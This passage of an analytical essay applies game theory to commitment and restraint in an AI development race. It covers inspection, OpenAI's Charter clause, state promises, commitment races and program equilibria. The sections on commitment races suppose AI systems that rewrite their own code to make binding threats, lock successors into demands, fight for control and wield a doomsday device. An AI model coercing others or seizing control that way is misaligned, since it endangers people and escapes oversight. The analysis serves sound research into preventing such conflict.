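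The time unit is again arbitrary. For firms that discount profits at 10 percent a year, a lag of 0.61 is about 18 years. At 50 percent a year, it is under four years. At either rate, keeping a model private for a few months would not undermine restraint at a hazard of 0.9. But this result assumes that profits grow steadily with capability. If a secret lead of a few months could decide the race, the lag would have to be much shorter for restraint to hold.

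Faster discovery of cheating always helps in this model, unlike faster news of a stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them and report on their unreleased models. A firm that did this would give up the chance to cheat unseen, and its rival would then have less reason to race.

### What inspection gives away

An inspector who can confirm that a leader is holding back may also learn how the leader's technology works. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They found evidence of the problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalry before the Second World War,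 and in the Cold War.

Iraq had good reason to worry about inspectors. In early 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had used the United Nations inspections to spy on the Iraqi government. American and British aircraft had bombed the country a few weeks earlier.

Secrecy can rule out a deal that both sides want. Suppose a side that cheats gains 20 if it gets away with it and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. Inspection then deters cheating if the chance of catching it is at least 40 percent. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 15 to each side, but inspection thorough enough to catch all cheating would expose secrets worth 25, and weaker inspection would expose proportionately less. Each side will then accept inspection that catches up to 60 percent of cheating, so they can agree on anything from 40 to 60 percent. If the secrets are worth 50, neither side will accept more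 than 30 percent, which is too low to deter cheating.

AI developers face the same difficulty. To prove that it has slowed down, a company might have to show outsiders its training records, its use of computing power, and its unreleased models. Some of this could help a rival copy its methods. A government worried about sabotage might also be reluctant to reveal which data centres its most important projects depend on. The leader's restraint would matter most, but the leader may be the least willing to prove it because it has the most to lose from copying.

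Inspectors can sometimes check one fact without seeing the rest. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. In AI, inspectors might similarly measure how much computing power a company has used for training without examining its code. But they would miss a company that had found a way to make faster progress with the same computing power. An evaluator with full access could catch that and report only whether the company was complying. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator, which is especially hard to arrange when the rivals are in different countries.

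## Can the first mover be held to its own commitment?

An entrant will ignore even a perfectly visible commitment if it expects the leader to drop it later. This expectation is reasonable because a leader often has no further use for a commitment once the entrant has acted on it.

### A promise to share the lead

Suppose a leader promises to share its technology if its only rival shuts down its own programme. The rival has to decide first and cannot restart in time if the leader breaks its word.

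| | Leader earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps racing | 4 | 4 |
| Rival stops, leader shares | 8 | 6 |
| Rival stops, leader shares nothing | 10 | 1 |

Both sides prefer a kept promise to a race. But once the rival has stopped, the leader gets 10 if it shares nothing and only 8 if it keeps its promise to share. The rival foresees this and keeps racing, so the leader gets 4 instead of the 8 it would get if it could bind itself to share.

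Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that it affects even well-meaning governments. A government may say it will not pay for flood defences, to keep people from building on a flood plain. But people know that if they build there anyway, the government will want to protect them. Similarly, a government promises inventors a patent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could use it freely.

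Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow and difficult to change. For example, they suggested that changes to economic policy rules might take effect only after two years. Such a delay would help in the race if the rival could restart its programme in that time, because the leader could no longer surprise the rival.

### Hiring someone with different incentives

A leader can also hand the decision to someone who will want to keep the commitment. In the original duopoly, each firm makes 4 units if both choose at the same time. Suppose the first firm's owner hires a manager and publishes a contract that rewards the manager for the firm's profit plus 3 for every unit made. If the entrant makes 3 units, the manager does best by making 6, while the owner would do best by making 4.5. The entrant reads the contract, expects 6 units and makes 3. The firm earns 18 instead of 16, and the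 owner can offset the manager's bonus with a lower salary.

But the owner and the manager may secretly rewrite the contract. While the entrant makes 3 units, cutting output from 6 to 4.5 would raise the firm's profit by 2.25, which they could share. An entrant that suspects this will ignore the published contract, and both firms will go back to making 4 units. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that contracts rivals cannot observe generally have no commitment value of this kind. They can have some value if it is expensive to give the agent the same incentives as the owner, for instance because the agent is risk-averse.

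### Cancelling the contract openly

Making every change public would prevent secret rewriting, but the parties can still renegotiate openly. Suppose the leader signs a public contract to pay an outsider 3 if it fails to share. Breaking the promise would now earn it 7, so it prefers to share and earn 8. But after the rival has shut down its programme, the leader can offer the outsider 1 to cancel the contract. The leader then earns 9, and the outsider gets 1 instead of nothing. The rival can see this, but it is too late to respond.

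Willison (2026) traced a possible real example. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The clause appeared to end in April 2026. Only the two companies had to agree to the change, so anyone else counting on the clause had no say.

The simplest solution is to make the rival a party to the contract. The rival would lose 5 if the leader stopped sharing, while the leader would gain only 2, so the leader would not pay enough for the rival to release it. But competition law may forbid such a contract, or the two sides may have no court in common.

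A contract with an outsider can still work if the outsider would lose more from changing it than the leader would gain. For example, a customer that would lose 3 without the shared technology would reject the leader's best offer of 2.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied an incumbent that signs a public contract with its workers to deter an entrant. He found that the contract can survive renegotiation if the managers later know something about the business that the workers do not.

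For example, suppose that in the race the penalty for not sharing is 10. There is a 25 percent chance that the technology will be worth 20 to the leader if it doesn't share, rather than 10, and only the leader learns which. If the technology is worth 20, the leader would break its promise, because it would still have 10 left after the penalty. If it is worth 10, the leader would rather share.

When the leader asks to cancel the contract, the outsider cannot tell which situation it is in. By refusing, it gets 10 a quarter of the time, or 2.5 on average. A leader whose technology is worth 10 would pay at most 2 to be released, so the outsider refuses and this leader shares. The rival's average payoff from stopping is 4.75, more than the 4 it would get from racing.

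In this example, the contract with the outsider works only if the chance of the higher value, at which the leader would break its promise, is between 20 and 40 percent. Below 20 percent, the leader can buy its way out, and above 40 percent, the rival no longer trusts the promise enough to stop.

### What each remedy assumes

Each of the usual remedies for broken commitments depends on something that a powerful leader may be able to change.

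| Remedy | What it assumes | If the leader is a state | If the leader outgrows its enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | The investment makes keeping the commitment the leader's best choice | Can work | Can work until breaking the commitment becomes more valuable |
| Court | Somebody will sue and the leader will obey | Weak, especially abroad | Fails |
| Outside party with its own stake | It would lose more from a change than the leader would gain, and can refuse | Can work if it shares power with the government | Fails once the leader can outbid or overrule it |
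| Supermajority rule | Enough voters resist temptation, and a smaller majority cannot change the rule | Works while officials respect the rule | Weakens as the temptation grows |
| Automatic execution by software | The program has accurate information and controls something the leader values | Works only on assets beyond the state's reach | Fails if the leader can seize or replace them |

A sunk investment, such as an incumbent's factory, is the only one of these commitment devices that nobody has to enforce. But it is less useful for promises of restraint, because few investments give a first mover a reason to give up its lead.

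States can often ignore international courts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

**A domestic group with its own stake** in a state's commitment can sometimes hold the state to it. Charles II of England suspended payments to his bankers in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown depended much more on Parliament, where the government's creditors had influence. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that this made the Crown's promises to repay more credible. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697. The government needed the money for war with France, but that need does not explain why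 lenders were willing to trust it.

A first mover can make a promise harder to drop by requiring a supermajority of its directors to agree. Suppose each of nine directors independently has a 60 percent chance of wanting to drop the promise. There is a 73 percent chance that at least five will want to, but only a 23 percent chance that at least seven will. The protection is weaker if the same temptation sways all the directors together. A majority may also find a way around the rule. In 2013 the US Senate's rules required 60 votes to end debate on most nominations and two thirds to end debate on a change to the rules. The majority avoided both requirements by voting 52 to 48 to reinterpret the existing rule.

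Software can carry out a commitment without anyone's permission. A program on a shared digital ledger could hold a leader's deposit and pay it to a rival if the leader broke its word. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to make sure such programs run as promised. One is to attach a mathematical proof to each result, which at the time made even a small AI model 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to watch for violations and penalize them, which works badly when a rare violation can be extremely profitable.

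Sun and colleagues also describe how the intermediaries who order transactions can see other people's commitments and profit by acting just before or after them. Even a program that runs perfectly may act on false information, and it cannot directly check whether a company has shared its technology.

People can also undo what the software has done. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum ledger, and took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million at the time. The code had allowed the withdrawal, but most of Ethereum's users switched to a new version of the ledger that returned the money.

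### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

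This promise is vulnerable to time inconsistency. OpenAI gave up little by making it in 2018, but the promise takes effect only when AGI is near and OpenAI has the most to lose by stepping aside. The wording also gives OpenAI room to avoid keeping the promise. If OpenAI thought a rival had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and put its own chance at 55 percent, it could argue that the rival wasn't clearly ahead or wasn't careful enough to deserve help.

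In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that does not mention the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also said OpenAI would be open about when and why its principles change.

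But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact. It also has some legal backing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent kept control of a new for-profit company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), one condition was that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of those principles. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, listed the clause among the commitments that the final deal preserved.

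The California agreement is harder to escape than an ordinary corporate promise. A court in San Francisco can settle disputes over it, and OpenAI cannot end it without the Attorney General's written consent. But while the agreement requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, it does not clearly require the company to carry out every promise in it. The agreement gives the Charter's web address without reproducing its text, and changes to the Charter are not among the events that require 21 days' notice to the state. A rival waiting for OpenAI's help would probably struggle to enforce the agreement, because its terms apply only to OpenAI and the Attorney General.

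California has its own interests, but some of them favour letting OpenAI compete. In their agreement, California and OpenAI note that the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars in economic benefits a year.

OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission when they decide safety and security questions, which should make it easier for them to put the promise ahead of profit, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether stepping aside for a rival would count as such a question. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from autumn 2026, nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Still, the chair of the non-profit's safety committee testified that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and met no resistance, though delaying a model is a much smaller sacrifice than helping a competitor finish first.

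An agreement to stop competing altogether also seems especially vulnerable to challenge under competition law. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even agreements to cooperate on safety may raise concerns about restricting output or dividing a market.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to explain how it had prepared to carry it out. On 30 November, in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. But they also wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is an argument against stepping aside. The promise is still formally in force, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

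### A promise not to dominate other countries

A government's promises are even harder to enforce. If other countries expected the United States to gain AI powerful enough to dominate them permanently, they might attack before it could. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten those countries' survival even if it became able to.

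The first mover may be hard to hold to its commitment for two main reasons. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. The country's intentions may also change when its leaders do. If each new government had a 20 percent chance of being aggressive, the chance that the next three would all be restrained would be about 51 percent.

Patell and Guest's formal model shows why an expensive gesture could not prove that a government is restrained. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then go on to dominate. Patell and Guest call such spending a "sunk cost", but unlike an incumbent's factory,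 it does not change the spender's later choice.

A penalty of at least 50 for breaking the promise can change that choice. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to impose a penalty.

The United States could instead leave something valuable with an outsider. Patell and Guest suggest that it place AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. A much stronger United States might take them back by force, but it would have to do so before the host could destroy them, while also attacking its adversary.

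Another option is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that would cut power to military data centres if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Once a party triggered the process, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. But this penalty fell on a country much weaker than the United States. A leader might disable its own switch or build new data centres without one, and an adversary might try to set off the switch with false evidence of an attack.

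Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today, and are not sure it should. They also suggest more modest steps, such as designing AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Even these would need careful drafting. One earlier bill would have required consultation with Congress only for combat operations expected to last more than a week, so it might not have covered a fast attack by AI.

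These modest steps could still matter, because the promise may not have to be fully credible. Suppose, as in the earlier sabotage example, that a rival will attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10 percent. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that dominance is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would use it once achieved. The overall risk is 15 percent, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 30 percent, the total falls to 7.5 percent and the rival is better off waiting. The promise might also need to last only until the rival catches up.

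Patell and Guest warn, however, that being able to make binding promises could invite coercion. A robber gains nothing by threatening a shop assistant who cannot open the safe. Likewise, an adversary has little reason to extort a promise that the United States could later ignore. If the United States could make any promise binding, adversaries might threaten war to obtain promises about trade or military bases, as well as about their own survival. Patell and Guest therefore recommend research into commitment methods that work only for reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. Once such a promise had made an adversary feel safe, the adversary's threat to start a war over trade would also be less credible, because the war would harm the adversary too.

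## What happens when every party tries to commit first?

In most of the models so far, one party moves first. In a real race, several parties may want to move first, and each may be able to commit before it knows what the others have done. Competition to move first can then use up the entire benefit of doing so.

### Racing to adopt a new technology

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) studies two identical firms that must each decide when to adopt a cheaper production method. The firm that adopts first takes some of its rival's business, but waiting is cheaper because the cost of adoption falls over time.

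Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, as in the duopoly, but each unit costs 6 to make by the old method and nothing by the new one. While both firms use the old method, each earns 4 a year. If only one has adopted the new method, it earns 36 and its rival earns nothing. Once both have adopted it, each earns 16. Adoption would cost 400 today, and that cost falls by 10 percent a year. The firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

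In Reinganum's model, each firm fixes its adoption date in advance and cannot change it. In one example, one firm adopts after 9.2 years and earns 64 in present value, while the other adopts after 16.1 years and earns 40. The second firm doesn't try to get ahead, because its rival will adopt after 9.2 years regardless, and adopting then or earlier would earn the second firm at most 24.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms respond to each other instead. If one firm adopts just before year 9.2, its rival can no longer be first and does best to wait until year 16.1. Each firm therefore wants to adopt slightly before the other, which pushes the first adoption earlier and earlier.

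| Year of first adoption | Cost of adopting then | First adopter earns | Second adopter earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 160 | 64 | 40 |
| 6.0 | 220 | 55 | 34 |
| 3.6 | 280 | 28 | 28 |
| 2.0 | 327 | −6 | 23 |

The process stops at year 3.6, when going first and going second are worth the same. The two firms are equally likely to adopt first. Each earns 28, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had invented the new method.

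### When firms do not race

Pre-emption depends on a large enough gain from being first. If the old method cost 3 a unit instead of 6, a firm could earn at most 92.5 by going first. If both firms waited until year 24 and adopted together, each would earn 93.1, so neither would gain by adopting earlier. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that late joint adoption is an equilibrium in such cases. Racing is also an equilibrium, but in this example it would leave each firm with about 80. They also found that pre-emption does not generally equalize payoffs when there are more than two firms.

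Doubt about the technology can also prevent a race. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, models a case where the first adopter finds out whether the technology works and its rival learns the result without having to adopt it. If the technology in the original example has only a 60 percent chance of working, the first firm waits until about year 24 and expects to earn 43.2, while the second expects 44.5. Both do better than the 28 they would get from a technology that was certain to work, because this one isn't worth racing to adopt first.

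According to Hoppe, uncertainty about whether the rival can innovate also slows the race and preserves some of the first mover's advantage. And if research is expensive enough, each firm may prefer to let the other go first and then enter with a better product.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that a firm with a tiny head start can pre-empt its rivals entirely, so that no race takes place, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader.

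The evidence for pre-emption is mixed. Hoppe cites a study of American daily newspapers between 1964 and 1967, which found that a newspaper was less likely to adopt offset printing if its only local competitor had closed. This fits the theory, since a newspaper with no rival has nobody to pre-empt. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. In another study, covering 50 product markets, almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. Many firms that win the race to market may therefore gain little from it.

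### The commitment race

Parties can also race to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions will want to commit as early as possible, and that this can end in disaster. He was mainly worried about advanced AI systems.

The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses these payoffs, with the first driver's payoff listed first.

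| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to, and the first gets a payoff of 5. But if both throw out their wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

Suppose the drivers get repeated chances to throw out their wheels, and each sees the other's choice only after making its own. If neither commits, they choose again. In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each commits with a probability of 2/7 at every chance. Five times out of six, one driver eventually wins. The sixth time, both commit at once and crash. Each driver's average payoff is 1, exactly what it would get by giving in at the start, so the race uses up the whole value of winning. (There are also equilibria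 in which one driver always commits and the other never does, but the drivers may not agree on who plays which part.)

In Kokotajlo's account, the order of commitments depends on whether a party knew of the other's commitment when it made its own, not on clock time. Kokotajlo calls the agents involved both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they benefit from doing so and give in to any threat that would harm them if they resisted. They would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

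Even defensive commitments can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

For example, suppose two parties are dividing 100, and the second party has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each party 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party 66.7 and the second 33.3. If each party insists on the rule that favours it, their demands total 116.7, and they could end up at war even though each is enforcing a reasonable standard.

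### How an entrant can defend itself

One defence is to refuse to look at the leader's commitment. In the original duopoly, the leader goes back to making 4 units if it knows the entrant cannot see its output, which raises the entrant's earnings from 9 to 16. Likewise, if one driver in Chicken puts on a blindfold, the other gains nothing by throwing out their own steering wheel.

This defence works only if the leader learns of it before committing. If the leader has already committed to 6 units, an entrant that assumes the leader will make 4 earns 8 instead of 9, and a blindfolded driver may crash. Proving that one hasn't looked is also hard. A company could hardly convince a rival that it knew nothing about the rival's new factory.

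An entrant can also commit in advance to ignore threats. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that people who carry out all their threats, but make threats only when they expect to benefit, have no reason to threaten someone known to ignore them. He illustrated the risk with two people on an island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The victim becomes someone who always ignores threats, and is freed. Then the bomber forgets this and repeats the threat to get a coconut, and both die.

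How much an entrant risks by standing firm depends on the game. The loss is small in the duopoly, but in Chicken, a driver who refuses to give way to a committed opponent gets −9 instead of 1.

A partial commitment can also protect an entrant. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) studied two players who simultaneously rule out some of their own actions and then choose from what is left. If the entrant in the duopoly rules out making less than 3.5 units, the leader does best to commit to 5 units instead of 6, and the entrant earns 12.25 instead of 9. If the entrant rules out making less than 4, each firm makes 4 and earns 16.

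But the leader can choose its own restrictions at the same time, and Bade and colleagues found that such games usually have many equilibria. In a duopoly, the equilibria range from the outcome when both firms move at once to the outcome when either firm leads. In almost every game they studied, these equilibria are inefficient, meaning some other outcome would be better for both players.

The entrant can instead punish the leader for committing first by making slightly more than it otherwise would. If the leader commits to 6 units, the entrant can make 3.34 instead of 3. The leader then earns slightly less than the 16 it would have earned without committing, while the entrant gives up about 0.12 in profit. If the leader expects a similar response to any output above 4, it gains nothing by committing to more.

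### Would sensible parties race?

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, one objection was that only foolish agents would give in to whoever committed first. Suppose two people are dividing $10, you think an equal split is fair, and the other person demands $6 or nothing. You can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they would have done better to propose an equal split, however early they committed to their demand.

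This policy also limits the damage when people honestly disagree about what is fair. In the dispute over 100, the second party could accept the first party's demand for 66.7 slightly less than three quarters of the time. Negotiations would then fail roughly a quarter of the time instead of every time.

But the policy deters only people who adjust their demands to the response they expect. Others may have already committed to a high demand because they expected everyone to give way. They may also have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from theirs. Each side would then try to make the other adjust, and it isn't clear why either should succeed. Several participants in the discussion thought nobody had yet found a general rule for such cases.

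Another objection was that committing is risky for anyone who cannot foresee the future, so careful parties will hesitate. This should slow the race. But a party also has to consider what it would lose if its rival committed first, so it may still commit sooner than would be best for both.

Some participants doubted that the problem matters much, because a far stronger party can usually get what it wants without clever commitments. The problem does seem most relevant to rivals of similar strength, or to cases where destroying something is much easier than building it.

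Kokotajlo considered the objection that people rarely make ruinous threats. He replied that people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI system might be able to by changing its own code. He added that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

A natural remedy is a commitment with an exception, such as "I will demand 60 percent unless you have already made an incompatible commitment". The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, explained in April 2026 why this might fail. It considered two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something, but can only check after a delay what the other has done. Both may leave out the exception because the other could exploit it by making a high demand.

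### Programs that read each other

Computer programs let parties make commitments that depend on each other without anyone going first. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz considered players who each give a program to a shared computer. Each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. The simplest useful program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects.

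In the duopoly, such a program could set its firm's output at 3 units if the two programs are identical and 4 if they are not. This works like the leader's conditional offer described earlier, except that neither firm can wait for the other to choose 3 and then make 4.5, because the programs have already fixed both firms' output.

The comparison is so strict that two programs that behave identically but differ by a single space would not match. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria that rely on this comparison "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts.

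Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program of this kind in *Robust program equilibrium*. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and responds the same way. When two copies of the program meet, the 5 percent chance keeps them from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both programs cooperate.

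### Conditional promises that contradict each other

Conditional commitments can also be impossible to carry out. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises.

One solution is to make each party's commitment depend on the other's commitment rather than on the resulting action. If two shops commit to prices by advertising them, each advertisement would have to specify a price for every advertisement the other shop might publish. Similarly, suppose each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the case ends peacefully, and neither spouse can gain by switching to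 a tough one.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a rich enough set of such commitments, two players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. This holds even if both are free not to commit. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Tennenholtz had proved a similar result for programs.

Some of these outcomes require a lottery. In one of the paper's games, two players get 2 each if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. To average 5 each, they need a fair draw, which neither can rig, to decide who fights. Each can secretly include a 0 or a 1 in its commitment. One player wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random guarantees a fair draw whatever the other does.

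The folk theorem does not determine which outcome the players should choose. A driver in Chicken can always get at least 1 by swerving, so every division of a total payoff of 6 from 5–1 to 1–5 can be an equilibrium. Suppose each driver submits a program that enforces the division it likes best and dares if the other driver's program is different. The programs don't match, so both drivers dare and each gets −9. The drivers are still racing to commit, but now by choosing a program rather than throwing out a steering wheel.

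### Making a clash less harmful

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) looked for agreements that don't require the players to settle who should win. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this however the players would have played the original game. In their example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert and fear a war if neither backs down. The countries might agree to change the instructions they give their representatives, so that a failure to agree does less damage.

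The agreement has to reduce the harm from a clash without changing what each side wants to do. If each driver in the repeated version of Chicken lost 2 instead of 9 in a crash, the drivers would commit twice as often. The chance of a crash would rise from 17 to 40 percent, and each driver's average payoff would still be 1.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper shows how to do this when the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never concede on their own, because swerving is always better for them. But the drivers can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let what they write determine what they do.

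| What the drivers write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First writes "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First writes "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver writes "dare", for instance, the second concedes and the first pays the second 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots to decide whether they actually crash or both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each driver has the same incentives as before. If they played the repeated race this way, they would both choose "dare" just as often, but each would average 3 instead of 1.

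Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested such agreements on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common. But a game may have several safe improvements that favour different players, and payments tended to make it harder to agree on one. The dispute over who should win can then become a dispute over which agreement to use, although the players have less to lose.

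*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. Each program makes the same demand it would make without renegotiation. If the demands are incompatible, it proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts it if the other program proposes the same one. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which one AI system demands 50 percent and another demands 80 percent. With renegotiation, they would still fight for control, but neither would set off the doomsday device that one of them would otherwise have used.

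The Center warns that parties may demand more if they expect such an agreement to protect them. Each side should therefore join only if joining doesn't encourage the other to demand more. Some agreements may work only if the parties adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

### A cooling-off period

A proposal called Boomerang is meant to make the race to commit first less dangerous. The parties register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, and every commitment stays provisional for a fixed time. Suppose this period is one minute. One second after the start, Alice commits to dare. Bob, who hasn't seen her commitment, does the same a second later.

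Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw their commitment. Only Bob, who committed later, can make his decision depend on Alice's. His safest choice is to withdraw if she keeps hers, in which case she gets 5 and he gets 1. With ordinary commitments, both would have ended up with −9.

The decisions are sealed so that Alice and Bob don't race to announce that they are standing firm. Bob can still refuse to withdraw, hoping that Alice will back down, but both of them know that she was first and that he has a safer choice. Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, so they can replace a hasty result with a better one.

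Boomerang still rewards whoever commits first. It also fails if a party can make an equally firm commitment elsewhere, or can announce its decision early and have a trusted intermediary submit it. A party that expects to win an ordinary commitment race therefore has little reason to join.

### What the parties must see and enforce

All these methods need some way to reveal and enforce commitments.

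| Method | What the parties or their programs must see | What must be binding |
|---|---|---|
| Program equilibrium | The other program, before acting | Whatever action each program chooses |
| Kalai and colleagues' commitments | Which commitment the other party chose | The response each commitment specifies |
| Safe Pareto improvement by writing "dare" or "swerve" | The agreement and what each party wrote | The agreed actions and payments |
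| Renegotiation after a clash | The other program, including its proposals | The original demands and any matching proposal |
| Boomerang | When each party committed and, after the deadline, what it decided | The final decisions, with no equally firm commitments possible elsewhere |

These conditions are easiest to meet for software running on a system that both sides trust. Rival companies or governments would find them much harder to meet, because they can keep some of their plans secret and may have no common enforcer. A government could, for example, publish a program and then ignore its output.

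Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied safe improvements that rely only on promises the parties can check afterwards. The parties then don't need to read each other's plans in advance, but a party that breaks its promise must still have something to lose when the others find out.
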